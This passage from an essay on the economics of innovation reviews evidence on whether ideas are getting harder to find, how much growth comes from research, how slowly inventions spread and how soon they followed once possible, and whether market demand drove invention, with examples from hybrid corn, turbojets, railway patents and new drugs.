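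But these problems are also expensive to test. Galileo rolled balls down inclined planes, whereas particle physicists now need the Large Hadron Collider. Bloom and colleagues' equation, like Jones's, has no separate term for equipment. They divide all research spending by a wage, which converts the cost of a collider into a number of scientists. The 18-fold rise in chip research therefore combines more thinking with more machinery, and separating the two requires data on what research budgets bought.

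Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, tried to separate the effects of thinking and capital in the United States. They estimated the stock of research equipment and buildings from 1968 to 2019, and used it with research labour to explain patent applications. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between the two inputs of 0.7 to 0.8, so thinking replaces equipment only imperfectly. The productivity of research labour rose by about 1 per cent a year. They conclude that the capital needed to find ideas had become scarce, and that ideas had not become harder to find.

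Given their elasticity, the effective-researcher measure can mislead. A field might spend half its budget on people and half on equipment, then move half of its equipment money to salaries. If prices do not change, the number of effective researchers stays the same. But the field now has 1.5 times as many people and half as much equipment, and with an elasticity of 0.7 the combined research input falls by about 19 per cent. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, that fall would appear as lower research productivity.

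A 19 per cent fall is far smaller than the 18-fold decline in chip research productivity. A shortage of equipment could explain the whole decline only if the industry had given its engineers implausibly little machinery. The elasticity is probably more informative about the future. In the ceiling formula from the growth models, an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 corresponds to r between about −0.43 and −0.25. With equal cost shares, unlimited thought and fixed equipment would then raise research input between 5-fold and 16-fold, or between 13-fold and 81-fold if equipment takes a third of spending. These figures extrapolate far beyond the American record, and Forethought objected to similar estimates for that reason.

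Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, argue that research still produces ideas but that those ideas now lead to less growth. They matched American patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021. In their data, as in Bloom and colleagues', research spending rose about threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per research dollar rose. Doubling a firm's research spending went with about 20 per cent more patents in the late 1970s (an elasticity of 0.26) and about 40 per cent more in the 2010s (0.48). Earlier economists had found falling patents per researcher partly because they studied publicly traded companies, and Fort and colleagues find the same decline when they look only at those companies.

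Patents are only a proxy for ideas. But if firms had simply started patenting more trivial things, the link between patents and growth should have weakened, and it strengthened instead. Firms whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster around 1980 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. The growth common to all patenting firms, whatever their own patents, declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may be spreading less from one firm to another. Their estimates are correlations, as they say, so fast-growing firms may be patenting more because they are growing.

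*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank that employs Goldschlag, concludes that millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom. It suggests that slower diffusion, slower growth in the labour supply and politically connected large firms may be holding back productivity growth. None of these is a shortage of thinking in the laboratory, but Fort and colleagues do not test which of them is responsible.

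It seems obvious that progress in chips became harder, if "harder" includes the cost of the machinery. The national figures are much less clear, because ideas getting harder to find, scarcer equipment and slower spread of new machines between firms could each make research spending rise while growth stays flat.

### How much of growth comes from formal research

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, used growth accounting to argue that research matters less than most people assume. Their paper, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, starts from official American figures for 1988 to 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year, and total factor productivity by about 0.8. Privately funded research contributed about 0.2 points of that. Fieldhouse and Mertens separately estimate that public research accounts for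 a quarter of total factor productivity growth, or another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research contributed 0.4 points, about a fifth of the growth in output per hour, while capital deepening accounts for around half.

Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the remainder to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. They point out that research depends on equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. They conclude that using AI to automate ordinary work would add more to output than using it to automate research, because the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

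They consider the objection that the figures miss the benefits one firm's research brings to others. They reply that even if research caused all the growth in total factor productivity, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply that one per cent more research spending would raise output by about 0.3 per cent. One per cent more capital would raise output by about the same amount, and one per cent more labour by about twice as much.

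Their one-fifth share still understates the contribution of research. As in David's nineteenth-century accounts, part of the capital deepening happened because better technology made more machines worth buying. Erdil and Barnett put labour's elasticity at 0.6. In Solow's model, each point of productivity growth then raises output per hour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 points, once firms have added the capital that it makes profitable. On that basis the 0.4 points from research become 0.67, or 35 per cent of growth. This correction is rough, and formal research still falls well short of explaining most growth.

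The published replies mostly do not address the history. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of the argument but says AI research may be automated early, because AI researchers are expensive, mistakes in their work do little harm and few rules restrict it. It adds that automating research on chips or weapons could matter more to governments than general growth.

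A commenter on the forum LessWrong disputed the historical reading in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. The commenter argued that research and adoption contributed modestly because capable people were scarce. A scientist takes 28 years to grow, can think hard for only a few hours a day and cannot hold many things in mind at once, and the people who install new technology face the same limits. Slow adoption would then be partly a shortage of cognitive labour. A co-author of the article replied that the thesis concerned the effect of scaling up each input, and that technological progress as a whole also depends on infrastructure, tools and other labour.

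The commenter has a point, but growth accounts cannot settle it. They would show a small share for research if research were unimportant, but also if it were important and had too few researchers. Records of how particular inventions spread give some idea of what adopters were waiting for.

### What adopters waited for

Hybrid corn, which combines inbred lines to give higher yields, was already a finished product when Midwestern farmers took it up in the 1930s. Zvi Griliches traced its spread state by state in *Hybrid Corn* (1957). Iowa farmers went from planting hybrids on 10 per cent of their corn acreage to 90 per cent in about four years, while farmers in the South started later and switched more slowly. Griliches attributed most of the difference to profit. Farmers switched faster where a larger extra yield per acre and bigger farms increased the gain. Seed companies entered the most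 profitable regions first, because a hybrid bred for Iowa did badly in Alabama and breeders had to develop new ones for each area.

Part of the delay in adopting hybrid corn that looks like slow diffusion was a delay in invention. Alabama farmers had to wait for suitable seed because seed companies expected lower sales there and put off breeding it. Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing, which then had to be applied place by place.

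Electric power spread far more slowly, and factories were still converting to it in the 1920s, about 40 years after dynamos went on sale. David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) explains why the dynamo did so little at first. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning long shafts under the ceiling, with belts running down to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. Many early adopters replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else.

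The large gains came from fitting each machine with its own motor. Owners could do without the shafts, build lighter single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one machine without stopping the others. David found that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

An owner might reasonably wait to build an electric factory. Suppose an old factory costs $80 to run for each unit of output, while a new electric one costs $60 to run plus $30 for the building and machinery. An owner who has an old factory keeps it, because $80 is less than $90. An owner who has to build anyway chooses the electric design, because a new factory of the old type would cost $110. Owners therefore choose the electric design for every new factory, but it spreads only as fast as old factories wear out or the industry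 expands. If buildings last 40 years and owners replace them evenly, a quarter of them are electric after ten years.

The first owner would switch if cheaper capital cut the $30 to below $20, or if engineers found a layout that cut the running cost below $50. Capital limits adoption here in the sense that owners would have switched sooner had it been cheaper, but more cognitive labour could also have shortened the wait. This gives some support to the LessWrong commenter, though the new layout would have had to be good enough to make a working factory worth scrapping.

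In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (2024), Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer found a different kind of delay in French cotton spinning. Machine spinning moved workers from their homes into mills, and nobody in France knew the best way to organise a mill. Plant records from around 1800 and the 1840s show that the first mills differed enormously in productivity and that many did badly. The industry's productivity then rose mostly because the worst mills disappeared and new entrants copied better methods. Metalworking and paper-making, which did not need the same reorganisation, did not follow this pattern.

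The French mill owners had already bought the machines. They lacked knowledge that people gained by running mills, watching some fail and learning from the survivors. Cleverer owners might have needed fewer attempts, but they probably could not have avoided them entirely, because the best arrangement depended on how real workers and machines behaved together.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimates that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies, and that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries. The lags are estimates from a model fitted to how usage grew, and they do not identify the cause of the delay. Because they are measured from the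 date of invention, they can't be explained by a wait for the original idea, but countries may have had to wait for engineers who could adapt it to local conditions, as Alabama waited for corn breeders.

### How slow adoption slowed invention

Slow adoption often held back invention too, because inventors learned from use. Kenneth Arrow built a growth model on this idea, in which firms improve their methods as a by-product of production. As Crawford notes, Arrow drew on T. P. Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. Wright found that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number built.

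At that rate, five doublings cut the labour per aircraft to a third, since 0.8^5 is 0.33. If slow sales stretch the five doublings from ten years to 20, the same improvement takes twice as long, even with the same designers. Some of the correlation must arise because cheaper aircraft sell better, so the curve overstates the effect of experience. But to the extent that builders learned from building, a shortage of buyers or capital delayed improvements that designers had not yet thought of and perhaps could not have thought of at the drawing board.

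Electric motors are a likely example. As long as factories kept their shafts and belts, their owners wanted a few large motors, and manufacturers had little reason to develop cheap small ones. Architects also could not learn how to design a factory without shafts until somebody had built several. Owners were waiting for better designs, which delayed the trials that designers needed to produce them.

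Slow diffusion also leaves other inventors with less knowledge to build on. In Jones's research equation, the flow of new designs depends on existing knowledge raised to the power φ. If φ is 0.5 and researchers can draw on only half of existing knowledge, they produce 71 per cent (0.5^0.5) as many designs as they would with all of it. Much of that knowledge can spread through books and journals faster than new machines can replace old ones. The French spinners' knowledge spread slowly because it lay in how the good mills worked. Fort and colleagues suspect that knowledge has also spread slowly among American firms since the early 2000s, as leading companies keep more of what they know to themselves.

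## The timing of inventions: how soon they followed once possible

Griliches and David measured the delay between an invention and its widespread use. There was also an earlier delay, between when people had everything they needed to make the invention and when somebody made it. If someone had flown a few months after the first light engine ran, more thinking about aeroplanes could have brought flight forward only by those months. If the gap had been two centuries, something other than engines must have held flight back, which could have been either a lack of ideas or a lack of customers.

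A short gap between when an invention became possible and when it appeared is therefore more informative than a long one, because it limits how much sooner extra thought about that invention could have produced it. A long gap is ambiguous, since either a shortage of thinkers or a shortage of buyers could have caused it.

### Dating 190 inventions

Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, estimated these gaps in 2026 for about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He had taken the list from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions for an earlier study. He used Anthropic's language model Claude to estimate two dates for each invention. The earliest plausible date is roughly when a determined inventor could first have built a working example. The earliest straightforward date is when the parts and knowledge had become easy to obtain.

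The economist Alex Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) that most of the inventions Potter studied could not have come much earlier, but some could have come far sooner. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete had the longest delays, followed by canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically. Potter also found that delays were shorter after 1900, and that inventors more often had to wait for a technology than for a scientific discovery.

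The finding about science counts against the simplest version of the view that thinking limits progress, in which engineers have to wait for scientific theory. It doesn't count against the view that practical thinking was a limit, since somebody had to work out how to make the missing metal or bearing. The narrowing after 1900 may be partly arithmetic, because a device invented in 1950 that needed the vacuum tube amplifier, invented in 1907, could not have come more than 43 years after it became possible.

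All the dates are one model's judgement. Potter published the prompt and the full output for each invention, so anyone can check them. But the model learned from histories written after the event, and historians like to explain why a thing happened when it did, which probably biases the estimates towards short gaps. Asking only for a "working example" has the opposite effect, because a demonstration can come long before a version that anyone would use. The list also can't include inventions that nobody has thought of yet. One that became possible in 1850 would already have a longer gap than any in the study.

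### Four gaps

Tabarrok dates the first engine with enough power for its weight to about 1880, which would make powered flight feasible in the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later. Much of their remaining work did not involve engines. From 1899 to 1902 they learned to control gliders and measured the lift of wing shapes in a small wind tunnel, using money from their bicycle business. Thinking and cheap experiments were probably the limit in those last 15 years. Since gliders need no engine, more people could have done the same work decades earlier and had a controllable aircraft ready when the engine arrived, which would have saved at most 15 years.

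Inadequate components held back the turbojet. The engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and passes the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. The energy left over becomes thrust. Suppose a perfect compressor would need 100 units of work and a perfect turbine would deliver 200. If both are 70 per cent efficient, the compressor needs 143 units (100/0.7) and the turbine delivers 140, so the engine cannot keep itself running. At 80 per cent, the compressor needs 125 and the turbine delivers 160, which leaves 35 for thrust. A modest improvement in the components, or a metal that can withstand hotter gas, can therefore make the difference between an engine that cannot run and one that produces thrust.

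Frank Whittle patented a turbojet in Britain in 1930, and Hans von Ohain had the idea independently in Germany a few years later. Both had engines running by the late 1930s. Whittle let his patent lapse in 1935, when the Air Ministry would not pay the £5 renewal fee. The idea came several years before the money and parts to build it, so a second inventor with the same idea in 1930 would have made little difference without a rich backer.

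The delay before the maser, a forerunner of the laser that amplifies microwaves instead of light, depends heavily on the starting date. The maser uses stimulated emission, in which radiation causes energised molecules to give off more radiation of the same kind. Charles Townes and his group at Columbia University had one working in 1954, 38 years after Einstein described the effect. But they also needed good microwave equipment, which engineers had developed for radar during the Second World War, and the gap from 1945 is nine years. A determined group might have built a maser before the war, since physicists at the University of Michigan had already used homemade tubes to measure how ammonia, the gas in Townes's maser, absorbs microwaves. The idea was not rare by the early 1950s, when Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were also working on it in Moscow.

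General anaesthesia is the hardest of the four to explain without a shortage of thought. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, and in 1800 Humphry Davy suggested in print that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, operated on a patient under ether in 1842, and William Morton demonstrated it in Boston in 1846. The apparatus was a cloth or a glass vessel, so capital was not the obstacle, and patients had good reason to want it. Surgeons may have been less keen, since infection killed many patients after long operations anyway. "Shortage of thought" is also a slightly odd description, because the idea had been in print for 42 years and nobody had taken it seriously enough to try it on a patient.

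### When a gap needs explaining

Jason Crawford, who writes Roots of Progress, thinks people ask "why did it take so long?" about too many inventions. He measures the delay only from when an invention was technically possible and had a market. Technical possibility includes the scientific foundations, components, materials and manufacturing techniques. Having a market means that someone can make the invention at a price others will pay. Printers in Korea used movable type before Gutenberg, but Crawford thinks it had no large market there and so changed little.

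Even with both gates open, an invention takes time, because somebody has to have the idea, drop other work, find money and get through the failures. Crawford says the wait depends on the total research effort in the field, how fast researchers communicate, the size of the market, and taboos. In the 1600s, for example, people still frowned on labour-saving devices. He therefore finds it unsurprising if a recent invention took many years, one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century several decades, and an older one centuries.

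But a normal gap can still be caused by too few thinkers. Crawford compares invention to a random process. If, for example, each inventor working on a problem has a 1 per cent chance of solving it in any year, four inventors take about 25 years on average and forty take about three. Either wait is normal for that number of inventors. So Crawford and somebody who believes that thinking limited progress could agree on every date but still disagree about what caused the gaps.

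Crawford's *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"* sets out what would show that an invention could not have come before some enabling technology. There should be a strong motive for the invention, earlier attempts that worked but fell short, and a measurable difference that the new component made. His example is the electronic computer. The ENIAC, finished in 1945, used vacuum tubes to multiply more than 2,000 times as fast as the Harvard Mark I, which used magnetic relays. Crawford is therefore confident that no practical computer could have come before 1907. He is much less sure about the 38 years that followed, when the only thing missing may have been a key insight.

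Showing that an invention could have come earlier requires checking every part and process. Crawford once described the first ancestor of the bicycle as wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies, but a reader pointed out that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were much newer. The flying shuttle, which let a weaver work faster, is a stronger example. Crawford's list of late inventions on The Roots of Progress includes an analysis by the historian Anton Howes, who found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to the shuttle before 1733. Cloth was a major industry, so a lack of demand does not plausibly explain the delay.

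Crawford wrote that he could not immediately think of a gap that his two gates and list of factors failed to explain. One of his readers reasonably objected that social context can explain any delay, which makes the model hard to falsify. The gates are useful for ruling out bad examples, but the model allows delays of anywhere from a few years to several centuries, so its fit with the record isn't strong evidence for it.

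### Several inventors at once

If thinkers capable of an invention were plentiful, several of them should often have reached it at about the same time. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 such cases in 1922, including calculus, the telephone and sunspots, which four astronomers reported in 1611. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 261. He argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and others made them again.

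Merton also thought that many discoveries have a single author only because others pursuing them stopped when they heard the news. His evidence, as the historian John Hedley Brooke describes it, was how anxious scientists are to publish first. According to the abstract of Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. So even Merton's inevitable discoveries depend on enough people thinking about them.

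Mark Lemley, a patent lawyer, extended the argument to technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. He adds that inventions with a single source often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. The legal blog Written Description (2011) lists penicillin and the photocopier among his exceptions.

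John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), dispute Lemley's accounts of Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt, Fleming and the Selden car patent. IPBiz (2016), a blog on patent law, objects that the "simultaneous" inventors often had different inventions, so losing one would have mattered. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley describes inventors as both building on each other's work and racing each other. That is believable, but inventors who build on each other's work are not independent, and losing the first might have delayed the rest.

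Ogburn and Thomas's entry for ether lists five people, Long, Morton, Charles Jackson, James Robinson and Robert Liston, but only Long's and Morton's inventions were independent. Jackson had advised Morton, and Robinson and Liston used ether in London in December 1846, after news of Morton's demonstration had crossed the Atlantic. Ogburn and Thomas admitted that some of their claims to independence were disputed and that some contributions were more complete than others.

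A more basic weakness of lists like this one is that they show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* Potter tried to estimate the rate in his earlier study, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), by classifying each of the same 190 inventions. He counted a rival effort only if its basic mechanism could plausibly have worked, and he tried to exclude copying. For example, he did not count Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, because Hancock had apparently studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

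Potter found that more than one inventor had made some kind of attempt at 105 of the 190 inventions (55 per cent). For 72 of them (38 per cent), more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other, and inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. The rate varied little by decade or by type of invention. Potter concludes that the ideas behind inventions are often in some sense obvious, because people facing the same problem with the same materials tend to arrive at similar solutions.

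Duplicate discoveries are much rarer in ordinary research. Clancy draws on a 1966 survey in which 63 per cent of scientists said that a rival had published their result first at least once. Since only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened to their current project, he puts the risk at about 2.5 per cent per project. In structural biology, where a central database records almost every protein structure, more than one team worked out the structure for 2.9 per cent of the proteins. Formal disputes over who invented first involved only about 0.02 per cent of American patent applications. That last figure is probably too low. Michaël Bikard explains in an article for INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share the credit for a scientific discovery but not for a technological invention, so the losing inventors leave less of a record.

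Much of the difference between Potter's figure and Clancy's comes from importance, because famous inventions solved problems that many people were working on. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy calculates that if a discoverer abandons an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years. At 10 per cent a year, that chance falls to 12 per cent.

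These counts also allow a rough version of the marginal test. If one inventor in a hundred were removed at random, an invention with a single maker would have a one in a hundred chance of being lost, and one with two independent makers a chance of only about one in ten thousand. The number of inventions would therefore fall by about 1 per cent times the share that had a single maker. Potter found 38 per cent multiple successes, so that share is 62 per cent and the elasticity of inventions with respect to the number of inventors is about 0.6. Clancy's 2 to 3 per cent for scientific papers gives an elasticity of about 0.97.

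This treats a lost invention as lost for good, though somebody else might have made it five years later, and it counts a near-success as a full substitute. It also assumes that the remaining inventors go on as before. Even so, it usefully corrects how people often read the lists. Simultaneous invention shows that some thinkers duplicated each other's work, but an extra thinker could still have added something, even among the most famous inventions of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

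Important results in mathematics went undiscovered for decades. Mathematicians need little beyond time, training and each other, so it would be hard to blame these delays on capital, customers or anything else but thinking. Clancy cites work on the Cold War, when Soviet and American mathematicians were largely cut off from each other. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

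### Where the prerequisites came from

A larger problem with using short gaps as evidence that thought was plentiful is that each gap starts when the last prerequisite arrives, and that prerequisite was usually an invention too. Short gaps can therefore add up to a long delay. If ten inventions each depend on the one before and follow it by 15 years, a historian who examines any one of them will find a short gap, but the tenth will arrive 135 years after the first.

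How much faster the chain could have gone depends on how much of each gap people spent thinking. If they spent ten of the 15 years thinking and five building and testing, instant thought would have cut the total from 150 years to 50. If they spent only two years thinking, it would have cut the total to 130. Potter's dates give the length of a gap but not how inventors spent it, so they are compatible with either figure.

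The aeroplane's engine is a real link in such a chain. Nikolaus Otto built his four-stroke engine in 1876, and Gottlieb Daimler had a much lighter and faster one by 1885. Otto sold engines to workshops, and Daimler wanted to drive vehicles and boats. So the light engine came from thought, but also from the demand of customers who had no interest in aeroplanes. An extra thousand aeroplane designers in 1850 would mostly have produced better gliders, unless some of them had switched to working on engines.

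Even then, they would have needed accurately bored cylinders, reliable ignition and a suitable fuel. Machinists learned to bore cylinders accurately over decades of making other things, with tools their employers had paid for. Petrol was at first a by-product of refining petroleum into lamp oil, and had few uses. Somebody had to think of each of these things, but much of the time went on practice, building up equipment and waiting for another industry to grow.

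## Demand and price shocks: whether markets drove invention

If demand from customers determined when the light engine that made flight possible was developed, it may also have determined the timing of many other inventions. Schmookler tested this idea on American railways by comparing about 90,000 patents with railway investment and share prices over roughly a century.

### Railway patents followed railway investment

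Share prices, investment and patents rose and fell together. Around the industry's all-time peak, share prices turned down in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Over the whole period, patents generally turned one to three years after investment. Some of that lag arose because the Patent Office took about a year to grant a patent before the First World War and about two years between the wars. Schmookler claimed only that invention and investment moved at about the same time, which was enough to make it unlikely that waves of invention caused the waves of investment.

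Most patents cover small improvements, so a few great inventions might still have set off each boom. To check, one of Schmookler's assistants listed about 250 important railway inventions, and Schmookler settled doubtful dates in favour of the theory that inventions came first. Even so, at the low points of the cycle, important inventions began to recover after investment four times and before it three times. Growth in railway traffic and employment usually changed direction several years before investment did. Schmookler concluded that demand for transport drove investment, and that either investment or the same demand drove invention, except for the pioneering inventions that created the industry.

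His explanation rests on sales. Suppose a better railway coupling costs $10,000 to develop and wins its maker an extra 1 per cent of all coupling sales, with ten cents of profit on each dollar. Developing it is profitable only if the industry buys more than $10 million of couplings. As with electric factories, an invention also sells more easily when railways are already buying new equipment than when it has to replace equipment that still works.

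The explanation assumes that people are available to invent. Schmookler wrote that the supply of inventions depends on the state of knowledge and the number of skilled, creative people, but he left the number of people out of this paper. His railway data therefore can't show whether more inventors would have produced more inventions. He also excluded inventions that served many industries, such as engines, motors and bearings, because he could not assign them to one market. These enabling technologies probably have the weakest links to any single market.

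### Weaker correlations and looser definitions

Schmookler's 1966 book, *Invention and Economic Growth*, compared up to 23 industries. According to Scherer, differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in patents on capital goods, and 1 per cent more investment went with about 1 per cent more patents. Scherer used a much broader sample of 15,112 patents issued to 443 large American corporations in 1976 and 1977, and his team read each one to work out which of 245 manufacturing industries would use it. In this sample, investment accounted for 54 per cent of the variation. The elasticity was 0.69, so an industry that invested twice as much as another attracted about 61 per cent more patents on capital goods. The link was weaker still for industrial materials.

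Scherer also looked at the industries that produced the inventions and found that their sales alone explained 24 per cent of the variation in patents. When he allowed for how rich each industry's knowledge base was, with organic chemistry and electronics at the top, the share explained rose to 81 per cent. He found no sign that industries with fast-rising wages attracted more inventions in equipment. This counts a little against the simple version of induced innovation, including Allen's argument about high British wages, but the test is weak because it covers only five years of American wage growth.

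Comparisons between industries can mislead because a large industry tends to have more of everything. Alfred Kleinknecht and Bart Verspagen (1990) reduced this problem by relating growth in demand to growth in research spending across 46 Dutch industries, and still found a significant link. But this link doesn't show which came first, since research that improves a product also raises its sales.

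Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, objected to a related group of studies that had asked firms where their innovations came from and concluded that the market "called them forth". They argued that these studies used "demand" for almost any influence on a firm. Economists use the word for the amount that buyers will take at each price. If a new process halves the price of nylon and sales double, demand in this sense has not changed. Mowery and Rosenberg also complained that the studies asked different questions, so their results did not support a single finding. According to AcaWiki's summary of the critique, some studied diffusion when they claimed to study invention, and some sampled only on the outcome. Nearly every product that sold well had willing buyers, so a sample of successes will always make demand look decisive.

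Rosenberg had already made a more basic objection in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974). He took Schmookler to assume that the supply of inventions is perfectly elastic at the same price in every industry, so that customers can have as many as they will pay for. Rosenberg replied that some branches of knowledge advance long before others, so invention can be possible in one industry while it is still out of reach in another. Scherer's jump from 24 to 81 per cent supports this argument.

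### When the shock came from outside

To separate demand's effect on invention from invention's effect on sales, economists look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes the market for some products but not others. One was the American Civil War, when the Union navy blockaded Southern ports. British mills, which had depended heavily on Southern cotton, had to turn to lower-quality Indian cotton. In a supplement to his main study, Hanlon tracks the blockade through the gap between cotton prices in New Orleans and Liverpool.

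Inventors then had two competing incentives. American cotton had become scarce and expensive, which rewarded any method of using less of it, but Indian cotton had become the larger market, which rewarded machines that handled it better. Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change predicts that inventors will favor the larger market if mills can switch fairly easily between the two. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, found that inventors did develop technologies that made Indian cotton more productive, and that its price relative to American cotton returned to its pre-war level even though its relative supply had grown.

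The return of the price is the more surprising result, because an input that becomes more plentiful normally gets cheaper. In the standard formula,

relative price = (relative productivity)^((σ−1)/σ) × (relative quantity)^(−1/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two cottons. Suppose σ is 4 and the relative supply of Indian cotton doubles. Its relative price falls by 16 per cent (2^(−1/4) = 0.84). If new machinery then makes a pound of Indian cotton 26 per cent more productive, the price is back where it started. If σ were 1, the first exponent would be zero and no improvement in machinery could bring the price back. Hanlon's result is therefore good evidence that the availability of an input redirected invention within a few years, in an industry where the inputs were close substitutes.

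Evidence on energy prices is similar and covers a longer period. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, cite a study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins of the air conditioners sold by Sears, the American retailer. The air conditioners improved both before and after 1980, but in different ways. From 1960 to 1980 the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. From 1980 to 1990, after energy prices had risen, its efficiency improved a lot while its cost barely changed.

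David Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, measured how American patenting responded to energy prices from 1970 to 1994. He found that a 1 per cent rise in energy prices increased patenting in energy technologies by about 0.35 per cent in the long run, with more than half of the effect occurring within five years. He also used citations between patents to estimate how much useful earlier work inventors could build on, and found that this affected patenting too.

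Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, compared car makers that faced different fuel prices because they sold in countries with different fuel taxes. A 1 per cent rise in the fuel price a firm faced was associated with about 1 per cent more patents on clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 0.6 per cent fewer on combustion engines. Firms with a long record in combustion engines tended to stay with them, so past knowledge also affected what they invented.

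### Two estimates for new drugs

The pharmaceutical industry should suit this kind of test because drugs have separate markets and regulators record every approval. Acemoglu and Linn based their test on the ageing of the baby boom generation. They estimated how much people of each age spent on each category of drug, held that pattern fixed, and recalculated each category's potential market as the number and incomes of people in each age group changed. Progress in the laboratory could not have affected birth rates decades earlier, so it could not have caused these changes in market size.

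As the baby boomers aged, fewer new drugs appeared in categories used by young people and more in categories used by middle-aged people. A 1 per cent larger potential market led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs, and 4 to 6 per cent more drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States. Demographic change is predictable, and Acemoglu and Linn conclude that firms responded to it 10 to 20 years ahead.

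In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015), Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.23, no more than one-seventeenth of Acemoglu and Linn's estimate. Most of the gap arises because the two teams measure the market differently. Dubois and colleagues use expected revenue, while Acemoglu and Linn use potential market size, which counts only people and their incomes. Using a second source of data, Acemoglu and Linn estimate that actual spending grows by about 4 per cent when the potential market grows by 1 per cent. Measured against actual spending, their elasticity is therefore about 1 for all non-generic drugs and 1 to 1.5 for new active ingredients.

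The estimates still differ by a factor of four to seven. If a market doubles in size, an elasticity of 1 implies twice as many new drugs, while an elasticity of 0.23 implies only 17 per cent more. Dubois and colleagues used newer data and methods, and they think a figure below 1 is plausible because regulatory approval has become more expensive and the easier discoveries have already been made. As a check, they calculate that their estimate implies firms need $2.5 billion of extra revenue for each additional new drug. Production and distribution take about half of that, which leaves $1.25 billion to cover a development cost that accountants put at $800 million to $1 billion.

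The conversion from potential to actual spending is also rough. New drugs lead people to spend more, so innovation may have caused some of the 4 per cent. Removing that part would raise Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity and widen the gap again. The smaller figure seems more believable for a later period, mainly because it avoids the conversion.

A third estimate is hard to reconcile with it. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes a study of Medicare Part D, the American programme that extended drug coverage for older people, which found an elasticity of about 2.8 for drug approvals from 2008. Approval usually comes 10 to 15 years after research, and the programme began only in 2006, so much of that response must have come from projects already under way, which firms pushed ahead or did not abandon.

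| Study | What changed | What responded | Response to a 1 per cent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmookler (1966 book) | Investment, across industries | Patents on capital goods | About 1% |
| Scherer | Investment, across industries | Patents on capital goods | 0.69% |
| Hanlon | Loss of American cotton | Technology for Indian cotton | No percentage; relative price of Indian cotton recovered |
| Popp | Energy prices | Energy patents | 0.35% in the long run |
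| Aghion and colleagues | Fuel prices | Car patents | About 1% more clean, 0.6% fewer combustion |
| Acemoglu and Linn | Potential drug market | New non-generic drugs | 4% (about 1% against actual spending) |
| Dubois and colleagues | Expected drug revenue | New active ingredients | 0.23% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. A 1 per cent rise in fuel prices matters little to a car maker, whereas 1 per cent more revenue directly raises what a drug firm can earn. But nearly all the percentages are positive, and the cotton, fuel and demographic shocks make it hard to argue that inventors responded only to developments within science.

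### Steering invention or adding to it

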